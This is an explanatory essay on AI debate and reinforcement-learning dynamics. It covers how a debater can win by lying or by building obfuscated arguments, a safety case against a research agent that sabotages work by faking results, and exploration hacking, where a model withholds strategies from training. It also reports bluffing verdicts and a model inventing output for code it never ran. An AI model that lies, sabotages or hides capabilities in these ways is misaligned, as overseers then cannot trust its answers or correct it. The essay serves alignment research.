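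A judge can even settle questions that are too large for her to check in full. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose one debater claims 26. It must also give a count for each half, so it claims 16 up to 50 and 10 from 51 to 100. Its opponent knows there are only 15 primes up to 50 and challenges that half. The first debater then has to split that half again, and after about seven splits it is defending a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add up some counts and test that number, and doubling the range adds only one more split. Irving and colleagues prove that perfect play in such debates can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

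In the prime-counting debate, a liar always loses to an opponent that plays well. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that debates on ordinary questions are similar, because it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hope that, if this is true, both debaters will try to tell the truth in *all* equilibria of the game.

Saying that honesty is the only winning strategy is a stronger claim than saying that it is an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the same average result, which is a 50% chance of winning if neither side has an advantage. A dishonest strategy that guarantees this result is also an equilibrium strategy. To rule this out, we have to show that every dishonest strategy loses more than half the time to some opponent.

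Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which lying sometimes beat honesty. The judge was a neural network that identified handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. On the other 11.1%, the liar could have won with at least one false digit, often because it could make a 5 look like an 8 or a 4 look like a 9. When the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

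### How long can a lie last?

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski considers a judge who can fall for a clever argument. He assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation of why it is bad, and that every bad defeater has its own defeater. In the comments on the essay, he and Rohin Shah worked out when this is enough to make debaters honest, which depends on whether a liar eventually runs out of convincing replies.

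Suppose a liar can find a plausible answer to at most four objections, and the debate allows 20 statements. The liar will run out of plausible answers before the debate ends, so the honest debater will win. Honesty is then the only equilibrium.

Suppose that every argument, true or false, has a reply that convinces the judge. The winner is then whoever speaks last, and honesty is only a weak equilibrium. Shah adds a middle case, in which most arguments end quickly but a few go on forever. Honesty then earns more reward than lying on most questions, but on the rest a debater can lie without losing any reward.

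Developers could partly check which situation they are in. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for her opinion after each statement. If her opinion still swings back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working.

Shah argues that when every argument has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the unique equilibrium. Honest arguments stood out because some of them had no convincing reply. Without that difference, the debaters know only that they can make statements and that each statement has an answer. For any honest policy, there should then be an equivalent one that is dishonest at least some of the time and earns the same reward. Similarly, in peer prediction, everyone could reverse their answers and earn the same reward.

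Demski accepted the argument in a note added to his essay. He prefers to assume that false replies are harder to find than true ones, rather than that convincing lies run out, because he suspects that a sufficiently intelligent opponent could find a reply to anything. Perfect players would still tie under this assumption, so any advantage for honesty would have to come from how training searches for strategies.

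Debate has an uninformative equilibrium, much like the one in which peer-predicting models always give the same answer. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models two debaters who want to persuade a judge and don't care about informing her. It proves that if there is a limit on how strong any piece of evidence can be, a judge who prepares for the worst equilibrium between the debaters will make as many mistakes as if she had ignored the debate. Game theorists call an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information a *babbling equilibrium*.

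### What does a lie earn?

Demski originally hoped to solve the problem by changing the payoffs. A debater with no true objection to its opponent's last argument can concede and earn nothing, or it can make up an objection that convinces the judge for the moment. This lie escapes refutation with probability *s*, either because the opponent finds no convincing reply or because the debate ends first.

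Suppose that a convincing reply earns 1 point and costs the other debater 1 point. The liar earns 1 immediately and loses it again if the opponent refutes the lie, so its average is

*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × (1 − 1) = *s*.

Demski proposes that a convincing reply should still earn 1 point but cost the other debater 2, so that the game is no longer zero-sum. The average becomes

*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × (1 − 2) = 2*s* − 1.

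| Chance that the lie escapes refutation | Conceding | Lying, +1/−1 | Lying, +1/−2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Under +1/−1 scoring, lying scores the same as conceding if the opponent catches every lie, and higher if even one gets through. Some lies will always get through if the debate can stop at random. With a 10% chance of stopping after each statement, *s*, the chance that a lie goes uncaught, is at least 0.1 however good the opponent is. Under +1/−2 scoring, lying scores lower than conceding as long as *s* is below one half. Picking a single winner at the end wouldn't discourage lying, because a debater that is already losing has good reason to try any lie that might save it.

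Shah argues that the +1/−2 rule also discourages true objections. Suppose the first debater opens with a lie. The second can earn 1 point by refuting it, but will lose 2 if the first then comes up with a convincing false reply. If the probability of that is *t*, refuting the lie earns 1 − 2*t* on average. This is negative when *t* exceeds one half, so the second debater does better by conceding. The judge then never hears the objection, and the lie earns 0, the same as an unchallenged true statement. Under +1/−1 scoring, refuting the lie earns 1 − *t* on average, which is never negative, so the second debater would at least object.

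Demski's own example has the same difficulty. A woman asks two AIs what to do with a $100 bill she found, and the first suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that she might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends doughnuts for her colleagues. The first replies that her friend Sally would take the kitten and that her colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes. Each AI has gained 1 point and lost 2, so both finish at −1. If the second had kept quiet from the start, both would have finished at 0.

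Demski discusses an earlier, related argument by Vojtech Kovarik for zero-sum payoffs. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if confusion leads to a draw, but may not if it makes both debaters lose.

Demski roughly estimates that his rule pushes debaters towards honesty only if a true refutation is more than twice as likely to succeed as a false reply to it. He thinks this may hold for many lies, but some lies are much easier to defend than others, and a debater can choose which ones to tell.

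### Flaws that neither debater can find

So far, the honest debater has known what is wrong with a false argument. In late 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a liar can often keep the honest debater from finding the flaw. They had people debate physics puzzles in front of human judges, and repeatedly changed the rules as they discovered new dishonest tactics. For example, some debaters used one word in two senses, so the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of its argument is under attack.

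They also had to change how they scored probabilities. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the other gives it 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever debater's number turns out closer to the truth, the one who exaggerates wins 98% of the time. They fixed this with a proper scoring rule.

Barnes and Christiano found no fix for what they call *obfuscated arguments*, which have many steps and a few errors. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the errors are. In their example, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, has any prime factors. A quick test proves that it does without finding them. The liar picks a suitable number *X* and claims that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false,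 but it can't reliably tell which. If it could, it could factor the number, which would take far too much computation.

The honest debater therefore has to guess which claim to challenge, and the liar can split that claim in two again. If each split leaves one flawed half, the honest debater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of following the flaw through ten splits. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could probably learn to trust the quick test. They were more worried by the physics puzzles, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they studied.

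A dishonest debater can look for a subclaim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports its answer, then does the same for the subclaim. After many repetitions, it is either defending something true or has accumulated so many false assumptions that it can easily defend a false conclusion.

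Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about the physics puzzles, and each had around 30 steps when it was less than half complete. The judge may see little difference between an honest debater who is almost certain of each step and a liar who gives each a 96% chance. But if the steps are independent, a 96% chance for each means only a 29% chance that all 30 are right (0.96³⁰ ≈ 0.29).

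A judge who trusts any argument that nobody can refute will accept obfuscated arguments along with honest ones. If she distrusts all long arguments, she will reject honest ones too. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust debate only when an argument is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't make it wrong.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

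A newer form of debate relies on that kind of robustness. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the second debater only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, rather than find the flaw.

1. The *prover* states whether a claim is true, and the *estimator* gives a probability that it is.
2. The prover bets that this probability is too high or too low, or accepts it as about right. It also splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
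3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims, which imply a new probability for the original claim. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover bet on, the prover gains a set fraction of the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that fraction. The fraction is smallest in the first round and grows by the same factor in every later one.
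4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two models repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, a human judges a small claim directly, and the prover's bet wins or loses the full difference between her judgement and the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The more the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's answer, the more often the prover also earns a small opening reward.

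Suppose the prover defends a false claim that depends on four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator can assign a probability of 0 to the whole claim and 0.75 to each subclaim, given that exactly one is false. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 3. If it then picks a subclaim at random and bets that 0.75 is too low, it has a 75% chance of gaining 0.25 and a 25% chance of losing 0.75, so its average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. The prover therefore no longer benefits from making an argument whose flaw neither model can locate.

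A dishonest estimator can try the same trick on a true claim. Suppose the claim depends on four true subclaims, each of those depends on four more, and so on for three rounds. The estimator insists the claim is false and keeps its later numbers consistent with that.

| Claim under discussion (all are true) | Estimator's probability |
|---|---|
| The original claim | 0 |
| One of its four subclaims | 0.75 |
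| One of the four parts of that subclaim | 0.9375 |
| One of the four parts of that part | 0.9844 |

The estimator has made its error smaller in every round, but the human judge finds that the last claim is true, and the prover gains 1 − 0.9844 = 1/64. An honest estimator would have given up only the opening reward of 1/256, so lying left the estimator worse off. But if each claim had depended on ten parts, the estimator could have moved from 0 to 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The prover would then have gained only 0.001, which is less than 1/256, and the estimator would have done better by denying the truth.

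Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with a condition called *ρ-stability*. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being answered wrongly, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. For a true claim that depends on all its subclaims being true, ρ is the number of subclaims. Under the rules, the stakes grow by the same factor of ρ from each round to the next. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong and corrects the theorem.

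An argument can have many parts and still be stable. Suppose 80 out of 120 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies support it. Overturning that majority would require 20 of the 80 to be flawed. If a random quarter of the 80 are flawed, each has a one in four chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to be wrong. The conclusion is then four times as likely to be wrong as any one of those studies, so ρ = 4. The ratio is the same for 800 out of 1,200 studies. A mathematical proof with 1,200 necessary steps is far less stable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check such proofs instead.

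### How much is honesty worth?

The main results concern how often the prover's answer is truthful, which here means correct. They assume that an honest prover can answer its own subclaims correctly, so its honest answers in these debates are also truthful. Let *d* be the number of rounds in which the prover splits a claim.

Theorem 6.1 has two parts. If the prover can answer the subclaims and its way of splitting the question is ρ-stable, it can earn an average of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) by being honest, however powerful the estimator is. In the other direction, for any strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to

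(fraction of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

The error term η can be made as small as one likes, but a smaller η may require a larger estimator. This second part doesn't need stability. The prover may therefore be unable to win with a true claim that has only unstable arguments, but that doesn't make a false claim safe to defend.

Theorem 6.2 applies this to *Stackelberg equilibria*, in which one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy and the other responds as well as it can. If the assumptions of Theorem 6.1 hold on all but a tiny fraction of questions and both players come very close to their best strategies, then the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in *every* such equilibrium. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had only hoped for this kind of guarantee.

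The margin can be very small, though. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, honest play guarantees only 1/4⁴ = 1/256, or about 0.004 points, while the last round alone can change a player's score by up to 1 point. A prover that is wrong on 5% of questions loses 5% of that guarantee, or about 0.0002 points, before adding η.

| Rounds of splitting, with ρ = 4 | Guaranteed reward for honesty | Cost of being wrong on 5% of questions, before η |
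|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 1/256 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 1/4,096 | 0.00001 |

If η is larger than the figure in the last column, the theorem no longer guarantees that the prover loses anything by being wrong that often. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is already 25 million when η = 0.0002. The bound also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round, because the estimator in the proof considers every combination of true and false answers. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. These are upper limits, and a much smaller trained model might be enough. But the proof doesn't provide a way to build the estimator, because its procedure for correcting the probabilities requires the true answers.

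Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one could check whether training has worked by measuring the prover's average reward. With a margin this small, that would take many debates. If the reward typically varied by 0.1 points from one debate to the next, reducing the random error in the average to 0.0002 would take about 250,000 debates.

Still, the new rules improve on simpler ones. An honest debater that must challenge one of ten subclaims at random in each of three rounds will find a single hidden flaw in one debate out of 1,000. With prover-estimator debate and ρ = 4, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal should be proportional to 4³ = 64.

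The order in which the players respond also makes training harder. The estimator that defeats one dishonest prover may not defeat another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol that avoids this dependence by making honest, correct play a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the opponent does. A debater that follows the rules honestly defeats any defence of a false claim with overwhelming probability. A lie could still tie with the truth against an opponent that never challenges anything, so training still has to produce a competent opponent.

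### What would developers have to show about training?

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. They had prover-estimator debate in mind, and they define honesty as giving correct answers. Developers would have to defend four claims:

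- training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game
- in any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases
- the error rate stays low once the agent is in use
- the agent can't cause unacceptable harm with that many errors.

The last two claims depend mostly on how the company uses the agent. In the sketch, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. The developers regularly reset the data centre and keep training the agent through debates about its actions, so that it has the same incentives in use as in training. The argument doesn't cover settings where a single bad action could be disastrous.

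The theorems bear on the second claim only if the human judgements at the bottom of the debate are good enough. Buhl and colleagues expect the judges' random errors to average out, but not their systematic ones. Friedl and colleagues draw the same distinction for predictable mistakes, which reward dishonesty more than honesty. A prover might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose this. A debate about whether each claim is true also might not catch a research paper whose claims are all true but misleading, which is a form of the exploitable search problem.

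The first claim is about training. A theorem could establish that models of a realistic size can reach an equilibrium, and developers can observe when further training stops improving the reward. But training can stop at a *local* equilibrium, where small changes to either model don't help but a very different strategy would. Buhl and colleagues' only evidence that training can find a global equilibrium is that computers can efficiently solve Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table of payoffs. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence about large neural networks.

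Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy that would earn more reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might hold back a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. The safety case therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the models aren't passing up much reward. The researchers don't yet know how to get this evidence, and expect it to require new ways of looking inside models.

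One of their suggestions is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the models hadn't been holding back. For Theorem 6.2 to guarantee 95% correct answers with ρ = 4 and three rounds, the reward would have to fall by less than about 0.00004 points.

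## What does training do when the rewards are tied?

Prover-estimator debate rewards honesty only slightly more than dishonesty, and most of the other methods reward them equally on questions nobody can check. What the model learns then depends on the training algorithm and on what the model was already doing.

Suppose someone asks a model about damp in the flat from the earlier example. The model honestly reports the damp wall 30% of the time, dishonestly denies it 10% of the time and changes the subject the other 60%. An evaluator who can't inspect the wall gives 1 point for reporting or denying the damp and 0 for changing the subject.

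### Why the more common answer can pull ahead

In the simplest model of training, each answer has one adjustable number, and raising that number makes the answer more likely. For an answer with probability *p* and reward *r*, the slope of the expected reward is

*p* × (*r* − average reward).

The part in brackets is the answer's *advantage*. If the model never changed the subject, both remaining answers would earn exactly the average. Both slopes would then be zero, and training would not change the split between them. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that this holds for any number of answers with the top reward. The expected reward is the same however the model divides probability among them.

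But while the model still changes the subject, the average reward is 0.4 and both answers about damp have an advantage of 0.6. The slope is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the honest answer and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the dishonest one. Training pushes the honest answer up three times as hard only because the model already gives it three times as often.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule. The logarithm of the odds between two answers changes at a rate equal to the difference between their slopes. Following this rule in tiny steps gives these odds of honest to dishonest answers:

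| Share of answers that change the subject | Honest answer ahead at the start | Dishonest answer ahead at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 3 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 10% | 8 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| 1% | 24 to 1 | 1 to 24 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that a model will inevitably settle on one of several equally rewarded answers, but by their formula this happens only while the model still gives some answers with lower rewards. Otherwise, the advantages of the tied answers are zero. Their remedy is to divide each answer's reward by how often the model gives that answer, which pushes the model towards giving equally rewarded answers equally often. This is useful for generating a varied set of candidate molecules, one of their test cases. In the damp example, it would raise the share of dishonest answers from a quarter to a half.

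Real models do narrow in this way. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a set of problems that each have several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two neighbours match. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of problem with each of three reinforcement learning algorithms. The model's correct solutions became less varied in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, it solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 afterwards.

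The reward never favoured one correct solution over another. But a solution that becomes rare turns up in fewer samples, so training reinforces it less often and it becomes rarer still. An honest answer that starts out rare could disappear in the same way. d'Aliberti and colleagues keep correct solutions from disappearing by storing one example of each and training on all of them equally. If an evaluator can't tell honest answers from lies, this method would also preserve any lie she accepts.

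### What a penalty for leaving the reference model does

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Let π₀(*a*) be the reference model's probability of giving answer *a*, and π(*a*) the trained model's. Training then maximises

Σ π(*a*) × *r*(*a*) − β × Σ π(*a*) × ln[π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)].

The second sum is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

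π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) × e^(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(*a*) = β × ln[π\*(*a*) / π₀(*a*)] + β × ln *Z*. If we substitute this for the reward, the π₀ terms cancel and the objective becomes

β × ln *Z* − β × Σ π(*a*) × ln[π(*a*) / π\*(*a*)].

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum is another KL divergence, which is zero only if π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. Its odds between an honest answer *h* and a dishonest answer *d* are

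π\*(*h*) / π\*(*d*) = [π₀(*h*) / π₀(*d*)] × e^([*r*(*h*) − *r*(*d*)]/β).

When the rewards are tied, the last factor is 1 and the odds are the same as in the reference model.

| | Reports the damp | Denies the damp | Changes the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Optimum with β = 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| Optimum with β = 0.2 | 74% | 25% | 1% |

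As β shrinks, the optimum approaches 75% honest and 25% dishonest, which is the reference model's distribution with the unrewarded answers removed. The penalty breaks the tie by preserving the reference model's ratio of honest to dishonest answers. If the reference model had denied the damp three times as often as it reported it, the optimum would approach 25% honest and 75% dishonest instead. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that, with equal rewards and a weak penalty, the optimum itself tends to be concentrated. If the reference model gives one of two tied answers 99 times as often as the other, so does the optimum, which then gives that answer almost every time.

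The formula also shows how close to equal the rewards have to be. If guessing evaluators happen to split 55–45 in favor of the denial, and this gives it an extra 0.2 points, the odds fall from 3 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1 when β is 0.2. When β is 0.05, they fall to 1 to 18, so a weak penalty leaves the outcome largely to accidents in the reward model.

Dymetman adds that a real network may be unable to reach the optimum exactly. Suppose training could only reach one of two policies. The careful policy reports the damp 72% of the time, denies it 24% and changes the subject 4%, while the lopsided policy denies it 98% of the time and does each of the other two 1%. The lopsided policy earns 0.03 more reward, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 2.16, compared with 0.73 for the careful policy. The careful policy has the higher total when β is above about 0.02, and the lopsided policy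 does when β is lower. Lowering β to get rid of the last few unrewarded answers can therefore reverse which of the two tied answers is more likely.

The penalty also has to apply to individual answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a coarser version, which penalises only changes in the total share of bad answers. It pulls that share back towards its level in the reference model but doesn't affect the relative odds among the good answers or among the bad ones. If the evaluator counts both the report and the denial as good, this version wouldn't settle the tie between them.

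### An entropy bonus counts wordings

Some algorithms add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus plus a term that favours answers that are likely under the reference model. An entropy bonus alone lacks that term, so all exact wordings with the same reward become equally likely, however rare they were in the reference model.

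Suppose there are 20 ways of reporting the damp, each with a reference probability of 1.5%, and 60 ways of denying it, each with a reference probability of one sixth of a percent. The reports total 30% and the denials 10%, as before.

| Term added to the reward | One honest wording against one dishonest wording | All honest against all dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
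| KL penalty and entropy bonus, equally strong | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Entropy bonus | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 |

A model that denies the damp can say that the wall is dry, that a builder treated it last year or that the surveyor visited the wrong flat. If a question allows more false stories than honest reports, an entropy bonus favours the false ones. On other questions, the bonus might favour honesty, because an honest answer with many possible caveats can be worded in more ways. This effect is separate from a learner's preference for simple or fast solutions, which concerns how the model computes its answer rather than how many answers there are.

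### When a whole group scores alike

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, estimates advantages from samples. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose that in a group of eight answers, four report the damp, two deny it and two change the subject. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the six answers about damp each get an advantage of 0.58 and the other two each get −1.73. Training reinforces each report as much as each denial, but reports get twice as much reinforcement in total because there are twice as many of them.

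If all eight answers are about damp, every reward is 1 and every advantage is 0. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how the learning signal from such a group disappears, even though the evaluator has scored every answer. *ExTra* (2026) notes in a lemma that only the KL penalty, if the developers use one, can still act on the group.

Engineers regard these groups as wasted computation. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies, such as drawing new samples, skipping prompts that are likely to produce equal rewards, and calculating advantages from how uncertain the model was about each token. The first two save effort but don't distinguish an honest answer from an equally rewarded lie. The last would update the model even when rewards are equal, but the direction of the update would depend on the model's uncertainty, not its honesty.

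Near-ties behave differently from exact ties because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a reward model gives four reports 0.500 each and four denials 0.501, the advantages are about −1 and +1, the same as if the rewards had been 0 and 1. A difference of 0.001, which may be an accident of how the reward model learned, then pushes the model towards denial as hard as a real preference would. Some versions of GRPO omit the division and avoid this problem.

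### Training on coin flips

Researchers have also trained models with rewards that carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each answer to a mathematics problem a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Every answer therefore has an expected reward of 0.5, so right and wrong answers are tied on every question. The groups of sampled answers still contain both ones and zeros, so the model keeps receiving updates, although the expected advantage of every answer is zero.

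Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points. Accuracy also rose when the probability of a random reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, but a probability of zero changed nothing, because every answer in a group then got the same reward. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards mostly stayed the same or got worse.

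Before this training, 65% of the Qwen model's answers contained Python code, which it could not run. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Under random rewards, the share containing code eventually rose to 95.6%, and accuracy rose with it. Training made this useful habit more common even though the rewards didn't favor it. But a more accurate model isn't necessarily more honest about how it got an answer. In one example, the model wrote out a correct numerical "output" for code that nobody had run.

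Shao and colleagues suspected that the gains from random rewards came from *clipping*, a safety limit in GRPO. The algorithm often makes several updates from one batch of samples, and clipping stops it from reinforcing a token further once the token's probability has risen by more than a set proportion, typically 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This favours what the model already tends to do, even if the random rewards cancel out. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, they found no reliable improvement, though individual runs varied a lot. They first offered clipping as a hypothesis, but in their revised version of February 2026 they present it as the explanation and warn that such gains may not reflect a real improvement in ability.

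Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They used the same model and settings and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Without clipping, the accuracy of a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model also rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then training became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply.

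They argue that stronger models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most of the sampled answers are right. This explains why training is steadier for strong models, but not why those models improve. In their formulas, the expected push towards right answers under random rewards is zero, whatever the model's accuracy.

Another explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test questions before. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of their text, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. The improvement also largely vanished on a 2025 competition held after the model was trained. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the test format probably made the untrained model look worse than it was, so some of the apparent improvement may come from getting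 used to the format.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that the result depends on the starting model and the information in the prompt. Two models trained on identical samples and random rewards changed by different amounts. The effect of training on meaningless tokens also depended on whether they came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The question is still open, according to the review, because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. None of these experiments measured honesty, but they show that a model's behaviour can change a great deal when every answer has the same expected reward, and that the change depends heavily on the model.

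### A near-tie between honesty and bluffing

Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty when the rewards were nearly tied. In their experiments, an honest verdict earned *r* points if it came with valid evidence, while another verdict earned *b* points without any. They call the evidence a *certificate*, the program that verifies it the *checker*, and the unchecked verdict a *bluff* when it is wrong.

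| | Logic puzzles | Code | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | "Underivable" | "Buggy" | An answer |
| Certificate | A list of everything that follows from the facts | An input on which the program fails | The answer itself |
| Verdict that needs no evidence | "Derivable" | "Correct" | "I don't know" |
| How the checker works | It checks that the list is complete and excludes the goal | It runs the program and a correct version on the input | It compares the answer with the right one |

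In one code example, the program should return a term of an arithmetic sequence but uses *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. A model can prove the bug by supplying an input that requests the fifth term of a sequence that starts at 1 and rises by 2, since the correct version returns 9 and the buggy one returns 7.

Honesty and bluffing are tied when the ratio *pr*/*b* is 1, where *p* is again the fraction of certificates that are valid. To see what training does near this point, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a *lottery*. The lottery gives an honest verdict the reward *r* with a probability fixed at the model's starting *p*, whether or not the certificate is valid. The two rewards have the same expected value at the start, but under the lottery the model gains nothing by improving its certificates.

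With *b* = 0.6, *r* = 0.737 and *p* = 0.77, a bluff earns 0.60 and an honest attempt earns about 0.57, which is 0.95 times as much. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same logic model four times under each reward.

| | Lowest honesty measured in each run | Honesty after 160 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | 6–48% | 68–85% |
| Lottery | 0–1% | 0–1% |

At first, the model bluffed more often in all eight runs, as expected when bluffing earns slightly more reward. Under the checker, its honest attempts also improved. The share of valid certificates rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the reward for an honest attempt to 0.64, more than a bluff earned. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the certificates have to improve before honest attempts become too rare to learn from.

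The checker can't make up for a large difference in reward. When the ratio of honest to dishonest reward was 0.93, one of two checked runs recovered within 100 steps, and at 0.80 none did. Before testing harder puzzles at 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction, from a mathematical model of the race, that each run had a 4–13% chance of recovering. None of the three runs recovered fully, but they ended at 20–47% honest, while the lottery runs ended at 0–0.2%. At 1.07, where honest answers earned more from the start, the model stayed honest even under the lottery.

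### The early dip and the ceiling

Comparing *pr* with *b* leaves out the items on which the unchecked verdict is right. When a program really is correct, training rewards the model for saying so, and this also makes the model more likely to call buggy programs correct. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest exactly when

*p̃* × *r* / *b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* × (*W*ₒ × *c*) / (*W*ₜ × *b*).

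- *p̃* is the model's success rate with certificates, giving more weight to items on which it still gives both verdicts.
- *W*ₜ measures how unsettled the model is on the items where bluffing is possible. If *h* is the probability that it answers "buggy" or "underivable", each item adds *h* × (1 − *h*). That is 0.25 when *h* is one half, but only about 0.01 when *h* is 0.99, because a group of samples that nearly all agree gives little to learn from.
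- *W*ₒ is the same sum for the other items, where the unchecked verdict is right.
- *c* is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on those other items.
- *s* measures how far an update on the other items carries over to the items where bluffing is possible, relative to an update on the latter.

Without the other items, κ is zero and only the comparison of *p̃r* with *b* remains. In the code task, 1 + κ starts at about 2, so honesty has to earn roughly twice as much reward as bluffing to rise from the first step. In the main logic task, 1 + κ starts at about 3.7. As the model settles on the right verdict for the other items, *W*ₒ shrinks and κ falls.

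This produces an early dip in honesty. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the main logic model fell from 99% honest to 84–94%, then climbed back to 94–98%. The dip was much deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, one model went from catching 66% of buggy programs to catching none by step 30, and had recovered only to 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped training at step 30 might have concluded that the reward favoured bluffing, because they would have missed the partial recovery that followed.

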